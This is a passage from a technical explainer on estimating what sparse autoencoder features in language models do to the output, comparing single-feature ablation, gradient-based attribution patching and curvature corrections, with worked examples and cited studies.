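# Estimating the downstream effect of sparse autoencoder features from their top-activating examples

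## What is to be estimated, and what the stored examples contain

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. The individual numbers in that activity mean little to a human reader. The autoencoder rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Many features respond to something recognisable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

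Most people learn about a feature from its top-activating examples, the few text passages on which it responded most strongly. These show what activates the feature, which can differ from what the feature does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a feature that responds to words about cats and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Estimating a feature's downstream effect from its top examples means inferring this kind of change in output with little evidence besides the passages that activate the feature.

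### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. An autoencoder attaches to one point in this computation, and h is the vector the model has computed there for one token.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant and turns every negative result into zero. This leaves one number per feature, zero or positive, which is the feature's activation on that token. The decoder goes the other way. Every feature has one fixed vector, its decoder direction, and the decoder adds up all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

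ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, b is a constant vector, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this scheme to a one-layer model with 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Templeton and colleagues later applied it halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

Training rewards a reconstruction close to h and few activations above zero. Bricken and colleagues got the sparsity by penalising the size of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead kept the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, which let them choose the number of active features directly. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders had between 1 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

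Training a sparse autoencoder does not reward features for affecting what the model writes. Bricken and colleagues point out that their method does not use downstream effects, so they could use those effects afterwards to check the features. A feature can therefore describe the model's internal state well and still have very little effect on the model's output.

The reconstruction ĥ is also never perfect, and the error term, e = h − ĥ, can be large. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

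### Removing one feature

To find out what a feature does, the obvious experiment is to take it away and see what changes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form of a clean edit. If z is the list of all activations, z′ the list after editing and D the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, then the new vector is h′ = h + D(z′ − z). Set a single activation to zero, leave the others alone, and every term but one cancels:

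h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ

Ablating a feature to zero, one of several possible baselines, subtracts the feature's activation times its decoder direction from the model's activation vector. Computing this edit requires only those two quantities. The edit leaves the other features and the error term unchanged.

Editing h is better than replacing it with a reconstruction that lacks the feature, because the replacement also discards the error term e. The measured change then mixes the feature's effect with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction, as Lamsiyah and colleagues warn. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, the model's prediction loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The effect of one feature would be hard to detect against a loss increase that large.

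Sparse autoencoder releases differ in how they scale activations and decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues use decoder directions of length one, while Templeton and colleagues fold the length of each direction into the activation. Other releases may do neither. The product of activation and direction, aᵢdᵢ, is the same under every convention, so the ablation edit is too. However, the effect per unit of activation depends on the convention, because doubling the direction's length and halving the activation doubles that effect without changing the model.

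### Four different effects

People speak of "the effect" of a feature and mean at least four things by it. Let M be some number computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of a given word. The ablation effect in one context is the change in M when the feature's contribution disappears from one token of one passage:

Δ = M(h − aᵢdᵢ) − M(h)

This is the most concrete of the four, and it answers a concrete question: did this feature contribute to this output, here?

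For a given body of text, the mean effect when active is the average of Δ over all tokens on which the feature's activation is above zero. A different body of text can give a different average.

The mean effect over all tokens includes the tokens on which the feature is silent. There the activation is zero, the edit subtracts nothing, and Δ is exactly zero. It follows that

mean effect over all tokens = firing rate × mean effect when active

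where the firing rate is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. A feature that fires on one token in 500 and shifts M by 0.5 each time has a mean effect of 0.001 over the whole corpus. A feature just as potent that fires on 7 tokens in 100,000 comes out at 0.000035. The identity has a condition attached: each edit must touch one token at a time, with the resulting change credited to that token. If an experimenter removes the feature from a whole passage in one go, the model's attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, can change the output at a token where the feature was never active.

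Output sensitivity is the change in M per unit of change in the activation, measured at the activation's present value. It is the slope ∂M/∂aᵢ, which equals the dot product of the feature's decoder direction and the gradient of M with respect to h. Unlike an ablation effect, it leaves out how strongly the feature fired. It is also defined on tokens where the feature is off, where it measures how M would change if the feature came on slightly. Suppose one feature has an activation of 30 and a slope of 0.01, and another has an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.1. If M is linear in both activations, removing the first lowers M by 0.3 and removing the second lowers it by only 0.1, even though M is ten times as sensitive to the second.

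Which of these quantities to estimate depends on the purpose. To investigate a single strange answer, one needs the feature's effect in that context. To rank features by how much the model relies on them in ordinary use, the natural choice is the mean effect over all tokens, though rare features will rank low on it even if their effects are large when they are active. To steer the model by turning a feature up, one needs the sensitivity and the effect at activation values well above the present one, so an ablation result may be a poor guide.

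### Measuring the output

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called the logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. Four measures are commonly used to define the quantity M.

The logit difference is the score of one token minus the score of another. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses it for short stories with two possible endings. In one, a hiker reaches the summit and is either "injured" or "triumphant", and the logit difference shows which ending an edit to the story has pushed the model toward. The measure suits questions with two clear answers, but it doesn't capture anything else that changes.

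The log-probability of a single token is a broader measure, since it falls when any other token's logit rises. Cross-entropy is minus the log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, usually averaged over many tokens. Language models are trained to reduce it, so a rise after a feature is removed means the model predicts worse without that feature. KL divergence compares the whole probability distribution before the edit with the one after it. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Gao and colleagues report both measures when they test reconstructions, and for single features they also measure how many logits an ablation affects.

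The choice of measure affects the averages. Suppose that removing a feature raises cross-entropy by 0.2 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The mean effect is zero, so a reader could conclude that the feature is inert, even though the KL divergence is positive in every one of those contexts. However, KL divergence cannot serve as the M in output sensitivity, because it is at its minimum when there is no edit, and its slope there is zero for every feature. One should also specify whether to measure the effect at the edited token or at the tokens after it, because some features affect the output mainly at later tokens.

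### What a stored set holds

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lets users search more than 50 million features and related vectors. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each feature's page shows its top activations, some statistics, correlated neurons, and the output tokens that the feature most raises and most lowers. The same data are available in machine-readable form for individual features and, according to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, as bulk downloads for some autoencoders. *SAEDashboard*, the open-source program behind these pages, runs a model over a number of prompts set by the user and records the results.

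One Neuronpedia page describes feature 6859 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Its automatic explanation is "terms related to 'density' in various contexts". The feature raises the tokens "densities" and "density" most, each by 1.47, and lowers "Swin" most, by 0.77. The scan behind the page covered 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. The feature's firing rate, which Neuronpedia labels activation density, is 0.216%. Two other pages are useful for comparison, one for a feature in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and one for a feature in Gemma-3-27B-IT, a larger chat model whose scan used conversations instead of the Pile.

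| Model and layer | Text scanned | Tokens scanned | Firing rate | Active tokens implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 2 | 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens | 4.2 million | 0.107% | about 4,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens | 4.7 million | 0.216% | about 10,200 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, layer 40 | 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens | 122 million | 0.007% | about 8,500 |

The last column is calculated by multiplication rather than taken from a published source, and it assumes that Neuronpedia computed each firing rate on the same prompts. By this estimate, each of these features fired thousands of times during its scan, and a collection of top examples keeps at most a few dozen of those occasions.

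The number and length of the stored passages depend on the collection and on how it is later processed. Templeton and colleagues draw the examples in their paper from the top 20 texts for each feature. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) describes the runs that Neuronpedia stores for scoring explanations, which contain sets of twenty activating examples, each 17 tokens long. Across 500 randomly chosen features, Chen finds the strongest activation on the centre token in 91.3% of activating examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating explanations, starts from Neuronpedia's bulk export, ranks the examples by maximum activation, keeps up to 12 distinct ones and shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a baseline that caches the 1,000 strongest activations of each feature and then samples 15 of them evenly.

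The length of a stored example affects what can be measured from it. A 17-token window centered on the peak activation has eight tokens before the peak and eight after. It omits any earlier context and any effect that would have appeared more than eight tokens after the peak.

A stored passage comes with an activation for each token, including the weak ones and the zeros. An analyst can easily lose this information by working from a rendered version. *SAEVerbalizer*, for instance, marks only spans that reach 60% of the passage's maximum. The weak activations in a stored set all occur within a few tokens of a strong one, because a passage needs a strong activation to enter the set. Templeton and colleagues report that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A passage about one of those landmarks that never mentions the bridge would not make the top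 20, however many such passages the corpus contains.

Some collections keep extra statistics that partly make up for this, such as the firing rate or a histogram of activation values. Graham and colleagues consulted Neuronpedia's histograms when they selected features of differing density. Anthropic's feature browser adds passages from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that the browser leaves out what share of all activations falls in each band. The objection is a good one here, because passages from a weak band help estimate an average only if one knows how much weight to give that band.

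For rare features, the stored examples may cover a larger share of the activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a scan of 10 million tokens with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average across layers, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. Twenty passages may contain a tenth or more of the activations that scan found for a feature that fired 200 times, compared with about 0.2% for the density feature if only the peaks are counted. The scan split its text into stretches of 256 tokens. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% of the features never fired. A feature's firing rate therefore depends on the corpus and how it is split, and so does any average that depends on that rate.

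### Why the full record is usually missing

Ideally, a stored set of top-activating examples would come with the feature's dense activations, meaning its activation on every token of a large corpus, including weak values and zeros. Collections rarely include these because they take up so much storage. For an autoencoder with 65,536 features and a corpus of one billion tokens, the full table would have about 65.5 trillion entries and, at two bytes per entry, take up about 131 terabytes.

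Nearly all of those entries are zeros, so it makes sense to record only the active features. If 64 features are active on each token, that leaves 64 billion entries. Each needs two bytes for the value and, say, four more to identify the feature, for a total of 384 gigabytes. Storing twenty passages of 128 tokens for every feature takes only 168 million values, or about 336 megabytes at two bytes each. That is less than a thousandth of the compressed table and roughly 1/390,000 of the full one.

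The middle figure, 384 gigabytes, grows with the number of features active on each token, not with the total number of features, so even a very large autoencoder would be manageable by itself. But autoencoders are released in families. One for each layer of a 26-layer model already brings the total to about 10 terabytes, and publishers often offer several sizes per layer. The table also accumulates token by token, so somebody has to regroup it by feature before anyone can look up a single feature. The dense record is therefore missing mostly because of cost and convention, and a well-funded group could supply it.

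The other option is to recompute the record, which requires running the model and the autoencoder over the corpus. The scan behind the Gemma-2-2B page covered about 1,800 times as many tokens as twenty 128-token passages contain. Liu and colleagues note that such a scan is worthwhile when the results are used for many features but wasteful for a few. They instead feed the model very short prompts, such as "The" followed by one word from its vocabulary, and see which words activate the feature.

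### Three levels of access

How well an analyst can estimate a feature's effect from stored examples depends on what else is available. In the best case, the analyst can rerun the model on the stored passages and measure the effect in each one, either by ablation or, with less computation, from gradients, which also give the output sensitivity. The analyst must still extrapolate to estimate the average effect over all the occasions on which the feature fires, because the passages represent only the strongest activations. Estimating the average over all tokens also requires the firing rate.

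An analyst with less access may have the weights but be unable to run the model, perhaps because it is too large for the hardware, or may have only the autoencoder's decoder and the model's output matrix. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the output matrix shows which tokens' logits the feature directly raises and lowers, a calculation known as the logit lens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, added the results to the material a language model uses to write explanations of features. The calculation gives the same effect per unit of activation in every context, and it leaves out any effect the feature has through the model's later layers.

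The least informative case offers only the text. Outsiders studying Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model, can read the passages that Anthropic published for a feature, with the activations highlighted, but they cannot run the model or inspect its weights. They can only predict the feature's effect from what the passages have in common and from the words that follow the highlighted tokens. A Neuronpedia page usually gives its readers somewhat more information, because it includes lists of raised and lowered tokens that someone with access to the weights computed.

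## Rerunning the model on the stored examples with the feature removed

Measuring a feature's ablation effect on a stored passage takes one ordinary run of the model and one run without the feature.

### The procedure

1. Load a stored passage as tokens, with the marker that the model expects at the start of a text.
2. Run the model up to the autoencoder's layer and keep the vector h for every token.
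3. Pass each h through the encoder to get the feature's activation aᵢ, and compare it with the stored value.
4. Choose which tokens to edit, such as the one where the activation peaks, and subtract aᵢdᵢ from h there.
5. Put the edited vectors back and run the remaining layers.
6. Run the remaining layers on the unedited vectors too, and subtract the unedited value of the output measure M from the edited one. The result is Δ for this passage.
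7. Repeat for every passage and average the values of Δ.

The comparison in step 3 matters because many stored passages are excerpts. Bricken and colleagues ran their ablations on whole contexts, but their feature pages display only four tokens on either side of the selected one. Rerunning the model on only those nine tokens gives it less context, so the feature may fire less strongly or not at all.

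Some features still fire when an excerpt is cut from its surrounding text. EleutherAI took GPT-2 features that respond to a small set of tokens, placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and counted how often the feature still fired. In the earlier layers, a substantial share of these features did not depend on the surrounding text. If a feature's recomputed activation is far from the stored one, the excerpt has lost something that the feature responds to, and the measured effect applies only to the excerpt.

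### What it costs

Testing one feature on twenty passages takes 20 ablated runs and 20 ordinary ones. Testing every feature in an autoencoder with 65,536 features takes 1,310,720 of each, or about 2.6 million runs in total. At 128 tokens per passage, the ablated runs alone process 168 million tokens. That is about 36 times as many as the scan behind the Gemma-2-2B page described earlier, because a scan records every feature at once and an ablated run tests only one.

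The two runs share all the computation before the edit, so the ablated run doesn't need to repeat it. The ablated run can start at the autoencoder's layer. It can also start at the edited token, because in these models a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the autoencoder is halfway through the model and the edit is halfway through the passage, the ablated run takes about a quarter of the computation of a full run.

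Even without that reduction, the computation is manageable for a small model. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, so 2.6 million runs need roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about five hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Covering one such autoencoder at each of the model's 26 layers would take about five days, and a model ten times as large would take ten times as long. Editing each active token in a separate run multiplies the number of ablated runs again. Gradient estimates avoid most of this computation because they don't need a separate run for each feature.

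### Keeping the error term or comparing two reconstructions

Subtracting aᵢdᵢ from h leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a procedure that encodes h, computes the reconstruction error, sets the feature's activation to zero, decodes, and adds the error back. The result is also h − aᵢdᵢ. If the autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations, the feature's activation must be set to zero after that selection. Otherwise the next-largest feature would be selected in its place, and the edit would change two features.

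Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, discard the error term from both runs. They replace h with its reconstruction ĥ in the baseline run and with ĥ − aᵢdᵢ in the ablated run, so imperfect reconstruction degrades both runs.

As an invented example, suppose the logit difference between two words is 2.0 in the original model and 1.6 after subtracting the feature from h. It is 1.4 when the reconstruction replaces h, and 1.1 when the feature is also removed from the reconstruction. Subtracting the feature from h, which keeps the error term, gives an effect of −0.4, while comparing the two reconstructions gives −0.3. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original model would give −0.9, but −0.6 of that would come from replacing h with the reconstruction.

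Keeping the error term and comparing two reconstructions would give the same answer if M were linear in h. Real models are not linear, so comparing reconstructions measures the feature's effect in a model already somewhat impaired by reconstruction error. Keeping the error term is the better choice for testing whether a feature contributed to a particular output, because its baseline is the model's actual behaviour. It also requires no extra computation.

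### Replacing the activation with zero or with its mean

Removal need not mean setting the activation to zero. An experimenter can instead replace it with its average over a corpus, āᵢ, which changes the edit to

h′ = h − (aᵢ − āᵢ)dᵢ

The usual argument for mean replacement, that zero can be an abnormal value, is much weaker for a sparse feature, which is zero on nearly every token. It applies better to an attention head, one component of an attention layer, which rarely if ever outputs exactly zero. Forcing a head to zero therefore gives the rest of the model unfamiliar input. Zeroing a sparse feature can still create an unusual combination, such as a passage about density in which every related feature is active but the density feature is not, but mean replacement creates almost the same combination.

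For a feature that rarely fires, the two edits are practically identical, because

āᵢ = firing rate × mean activation when active

The density feature from Gemma-2-2B fires on 0.216% of tokens. If its activation averaged 10 when active, its mean over the corpus would be about 0.02. On a token where the activation is 40, zero replacement would subtract 40 times the decoder direction, and mean replacement would subtract 39.98 times. The choice between the two matters for features that fire often. A feature that is active on 30% of tokens, also averaging 10 when active, has a mean of 3. On a token where its activation is 10, zero replacement subtracts 10 times the decoder direction, but mean replacement subtracts only 7 times.

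The stored examples can't be used to estimate āᵢ, the feature's mean activation over the corpus. In this example, averaging the activations in twenty 17-token windows, each with a peak of 40, gives at least 2.35, which is more than a hundred times the corpus mean. Estimating āᵢ requires either the firing rate and a histogram of activation values or a new scan of the corpus. Mean replacement also changes the tokens where the feature is inactive, by adding āᵢdᵢ to them. The effect on those tokens is then no longer exactly zero, so the average over all tokens no longer equals the firing rate times the mean effect when the feature is active. Zero replacement is therefore easier for most features, but results for features that fire often should also be checked with mean replacement.

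### Which tokens to edit and where to read the output

A feature may be active on several tokens of a passage. Removing it only at the token where it is most active measures what that one activation contributed, while removing it at every token measures what the feature contributed to the whole passage. The single-token effects need not add up to this total. For example, if a feature is active on five neighbouring tokens and a later layer can take the same information from any of them, removing one activation may have no effect even though removing all five has a large one.

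Bricken and colleagues removed the feature at every token in the context. Their autoencoder reads the last component of a one-layer model, with no attention after it, so removing the feature at one token can change only the prediction made at that token. A single run therefore gives the separate effect of every activation. In a deeper model, later attention layers mix these effects.

The choice of which tokens to edit can affect a study's conclusions. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated importance scores for features from the last token of each sentence, then tested the scores by adding to the features' activations and measuring the change in output. The scores matched the measured effects better when they edited only the last token than when they edited every token. An analyst comparing ablation effects with another estimate should edit the same tokens that the estimate refers to.

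The simplest method is to read the model's next-token prediction at the edited token. Reading the predictions at later positions as well captures effects that pass through attention, but only up to the end of the stored window.

An analyst also has to decide whether to measure one token's probability or the whole distribution. Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature that is active inside quotations, especially nested ones, and makes the tokens that close them more likely. At most positions in a quotation, the next token is an ordinary word, so removing the feature would barely change that token's log-probability, but it could clearly lower the probability of a closing quotation mark.

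### Published ablations

Four published studies measured the effects of editing single features and differed on most of these choices. None used only top-activating passages.

| Study | Model | Contexts | Tokens edited | Output read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | Dataset examples from strong and weaker bands of activation | All | Log-likelihood of each token in the context |
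| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Chosen token positions; selection method not specified | One | All logits over 16 tokens |
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | Gemma 2 9B, several layers | Random active contexts, balanced across five bands of activation | Last prompt token and all generated tokens | Up to 8 generated tokens |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Task prompts: sentences from film reviews | All | One logit difference at the last token |

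Bricken and colleagues' design comes closest to rerunning the model on a stored set of examples. On each feature's page, they underlined tokens in one colour where the feature had helped the model's prediction and in another where it had hurt it. Removing a feature that responds to Arabic script made the Arabic tokens less likely, both in the strongest examples and in examples where the activation at the centre was about half as large. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature was more active, which is nearly guaranteed because features in a one-layer model act almost linearly on the logits.

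**Ablation sparsity.** Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature affects a few possible next tokens or nearly all of them. They removed the features at a chosen token one at a time and recorded the change in every logit, at that token and later ones. From the changes at each position they subtracted the median, because an equal shift in every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. They then joined the results into one long list x and computed

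(|x₁| + |x₂| + …)² / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

This is an effective count of the logits affected. If three logits each change by 0.2 and the rest don't change, the formula gives 0.36 / 0.12 = 3. Dividing the count by the length of the list gives a share.

Removing a feature gave 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for removing individual coordinates of the model's internal vector and about 64% expected from random changes. Feature effects are therefore much more concentrated than these baselines, but still broad. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 10% to 14% corresponds to 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position. A short list of the most affected tokens can leave out much of the effect.

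Ablation sparsity also ignores the size of the effect. Doubling every change in the list leaves the share unchanged, so features with tiny and huge effects can score the same. For a stored set, the measure is useful alongside the mean effect because it indicates whether a few tokens can summarise the change.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which measures how well a short description captures a feature's effect. The score was motivated by features such as one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but activates on text with no simple pattern.

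For each feature, the researchers drew 40 prompts of 64 tokens in which it was active, with eight prompts from each fifth of the activation range. They cut each prompt off at the first token where the feature fired. Ten prompts went to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which saw the tokens that the edit made more likely and wrote a description such as "numbers". For each of the other 30, the subject model wrote up to eight new tokens with the edit and up to eight without it. Llama then calculated how probable the description was after each continuation, and the score is the average difference:

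S = average of [log p(description | edited text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

The main experiment added to the feature's activation instead of removing it. A very strong edit can make the model repeat a few tokens, and such repetition is easy to describe, so the researchers tuned every feature's edit to produce about the same KL divergence. Their zero-ablation variant removed the feature at its natural strength.

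Features from the trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a random one, and features scored higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions shuffled between features. Features from later layers scored higher than those from earlier layers. The scores had a slight negative correlation with scores on a standard test of how well an explanation identifies the tokens that activate a feature. Some features that are hard to understand from their activating text are thus easier to understand from their effects, but such a slight correlation gives little basis for predicting which ones.

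Intervention scoring does not estimate how much a feature affects the model in ordinary use, because holding the KL divergence fixed removes the differences in effect size that an ablation would show. A feature that barely influences the model at its natural activation can still score well if it is boosted enough.

Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features on sentences chosen for the task, so a feature could easily be inactive in a given sentence, where ablating it changes nothing. This distorted one of their comparisons. They ranked features by importance using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and compared scores for the individual sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. The individual scores seemed far better at predicting the size of ablation effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 in their simplest setup. Among active features only,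 the averaged scores did slightly better, at 0.29 against 0.20. Much of the individual scores' apparent advantage came from separating inactive features from active ones.

Stored examples do not have this problem at the peak, where the feature is always active. A near-zero effect there still needs careful interpretation. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against treating a null ablation result as evidence that no feature carries the effect, because many features may each carry a small part of it.

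### What the average supports

A small average effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. One option is to subtract a random vector of the same length as aᵢdᵢ at the same token, which adds one ablated run per passage. If subtracting random vectors changes the output as much as removing the feature does, the measured effect reflects the model's general sensitivity to disturbance, not this feature's direction.

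With that check done, the average supports a causal claim about the passages, for example that removing the feature at its peak lowers the log-probability of the next token by an average of 0.3 across these twenty passages. The claim is causal because the experimenter changed only the feature's contribution and held the text fixed. It applies to the chosen edit and output measure, and to the activation strengths found in those passages.

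The stored passages are the strongest ones found, not a random sample, so the average over them is not yet an estimate for the feature in general, and a standard error calculated from the twenty values doesn't measure the uncertainty in such an estimate. Bricken and colleagues expect larger activations to have larger effects. They have a strong argument for this in one-layer models but say they have no watertight one for larger models. If they are right, the average over top examples will usually overstate the feature's mean effect when active, and finding out by how much requires measuring the effects of its weaker activations too.

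## Replacing each ablation with a gradient

A gradient estimate avoids the separate runs that ablation needs. It multiplies the size of the edit by a slope, which is how fast the output measure M changes as the model's internal vector changes. The slope comes from a backward pass, which starts at the output and works back through the layers. Developers use the same calculation to train models, so standard software libraries already include it.

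### One backward pass for every feature

Let g be the gradient of M with respect to h. It has one entry for each coordinate of h, equal to the rate at which M changes with that coordinate. A first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line near its present value, so for a small change δ

M(h + δ) ≈ M(h) + g · δ

Removing feature i means δ = −aᵢdᵢ, and the gradient estimate of its ablation effect is therefore

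Δ̂ = −aᵢ(dᵢ · g)

The product dᵢ · g is the feature's output sensitivity. Using aᵢ − āᵢ in place of aᵢ estimates the effect of mean replacement instead.

The gradient g is the same for every feature, so one backward pass is enough to estimate all their effects. The dot product of g with a feature's decoder direction gives that feature's sensitivity, and multiplying this by the feature's activation gives the estimate. The pass also produces a separate g for each token, so it covers every active token in the passage.

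The gradient saves more computation when more edits share a passage. With 64 features active on each of 128 tokens, measuring every single-token effect takes 8,192 ablated runs, while one backward pass estimates them all. Finding one feature's effect at its peak in each of its twenty passages takes either twenty ablated runs or twenty backward passes. A backward pass that skips the gradients for the model's weights takes about as much computation as a forward run over the same layers, so the gradient saves almost nothing in that case.

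Interpretability researchers call the method attribution patching. In its original form it compares two prompts, and δ is the difference between a component's activations on them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied it to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and, where there was only one prompt, estimated the effect of setting the feature to zero. The estimates were accurate in most of the model but too low in the early layers' main vectors and in the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

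Marks and colleagues also describe a possible bug. A program that keeps the error term usually computes it as h minus the reconstruction. Each feature is then added to the total once and subtracted once. The two slopes cancel, so the program returns a sensitivity of exactly zero for every feature. Treating the error term as a constant fixes this, and taking dot products with g, as above, avoids it.

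### When the output is saturated

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. As an invented example, suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and that a feature with activation a favours one of them. The margin, which is the logit difference in that token's favour, is a − 2. If M is the log-probability of the favoured token, the softmax gives

M = −ln(1 + e^(2 − a))

The slope of M is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Removing the feature always takes the margin to −2 and the probability to 0.119, but the starting point differs:

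| | Activation 8 | Activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before removal | 6 | −1 |
| Probability before removal | 0.998 | 0.269 |
| Slope of M | 0.0025 | 0.731 |
| Fall in M predicted by the gradient | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Fall in M under ablation | 2.12 | 0.81 |

At activation 8 the model gives the token a probability close to 1, and would still do so if the feature were slightly weaker. The gradient is therefore close to zero, and using it to estimate the effect of removing the feature gives a value too low by a factor of more than 100. At activation 1 the estimate is only about 10% too low.

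The gradient can also overestimate the effect of ablation. If M were the probability itself, the gradient at activation 2 would predict a fall of 0.50, while ablation would lower M by 0.38.

With the margin as the output measure, the slope is 1 at every activation, so the gradient at activation 8 predicts exactly the right fall of 8. An analyst can then convert this to a change in log-probability, which falls by 2.12 as the margin goes from 6 to −2. In a real model, which has thousands of possible next tokens, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), can replace the margin. Its slope is the slope of the log-probability divided by 1 − p, so it needs no further backward pass. This conversion follows from the algebra and removes only the flattening caused by the final softmax.

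Other parts of the model can flatten the output too. Later layers rescale h to a standard length before they use it. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length a, the rest of h is perpendicular to it and has length 10, and M is the feature's share of the rescaled vector, a / √(a² + 100). With a = 30, removing the feature lowers M from 0.95 to 0, but the gradient estimate of that drop is only 0.09, because the rescaling largely offsets small changes in a strong feature. With a = 1, the gradient estimate is 99% of the true effect.

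The gradient can be least accurate at the peaks of the stored examples. These peaks are the strongest activations that the scan found, so removing the feature there makes the largest edits. The surrounding text may also make the topic unmistakable and the next token nearly certain, as do the words that lead up to the end of "Golden Gate Bridge". This loss of accuracy is inferred from how collections select their examples, and its size will vary from feature to feature.

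If the rest of the passage would keep the model confident without the feature, the true effect is small too, so the gradient estimate is not far off. If the margin in the example were a + 4, removing an activation of 8 would lower the log-probability by only 0.02. The gradient estimate is even smaller, but few analysts would mind an error of that size. The serious errors occur when the feature itself makes the model confident.

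### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error by carrying the Taylor expansion one term further. For the removal of a feature, their expression becomes

Δ = −aᵢ(dᵢ · g) + ½aᵢ²(dᵢᵀHdᵢ) + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the coordinates of h. The number dᵢᵀHdᵢ is the curvature of M along the feature's direction, or how fast M's slope changes as the feature gets stronger.

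Their reliability score divides the size of the second term by the size of the first:

reliability score = aᵢ|dᵢᵀHdᵢ| / (2|dᵢ · g|)

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. A score near zero means the curvature barely matters, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. If slope and curvature stay the same, doubling the activation doubles the score.

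In the invented example, the curvature at activation 8 is −0.00247, so the second term is ½ × 64 × (−0.00247) = −0.079. Dividing its absolute value by the gradient estimate of 0.0198 gives a score of about 4. The score at activation 1 is 0.13, so the scores correctly mark the estimate at activation 8 as the bad one. But 4 is far too low, because the actual error there is about 106 times the gradient estimate.

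Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, the score caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off, so it is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for determining which are wrong.

Adding the second-order (curvature) term to the gradient estimate corrects part of the error. The program computes g · δ and differentiates it with respect to h, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The curvature term is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. This calculation takes one more backward pass and avoids building the full Hessian, which has about 5.3 million entries for a 2,304-coordinate vector, the size used in Gemma-2-2B.

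Each feature needs its own extra pass, because δ contains that feature's direction. Scoring a feature's reliability takes the same calculation as correcting its estimate. An ablation takes a single forward run. By this count, an analyst with one feature and twenty passages has little reason to use the correction, because ablating the feature takes no more compute and has no approximation error.

At activation 1, the correction changes the predicted fall from 0.73 to 0.83, close to the true fall of 0.81. At activation 8, it changes the prediction from 0.02 to only 0.10, while the true fall is 2.12. The curvature at activation 8 is as uninformative as the slope because both are measured where the curve is flat.

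Under a smoothness assumption, Zhang and Wang show that the remaining error is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the curvature can change along the path of the edit. Doubling the activation can therefore multiply this bound by eight. They reduce the bound by a factor of K² by splitting the edit into K equal steps and computing a new slope and curvature at the start of each. This raises the number of backward passes to 2K.

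**Integrated gradients.** This older method uses slopes alone, but takes them all the way along the path from the original vector to the ablated one. The ablation effect is exactly

Δ = −aᵢ × (average of dᵢ · g along the path)

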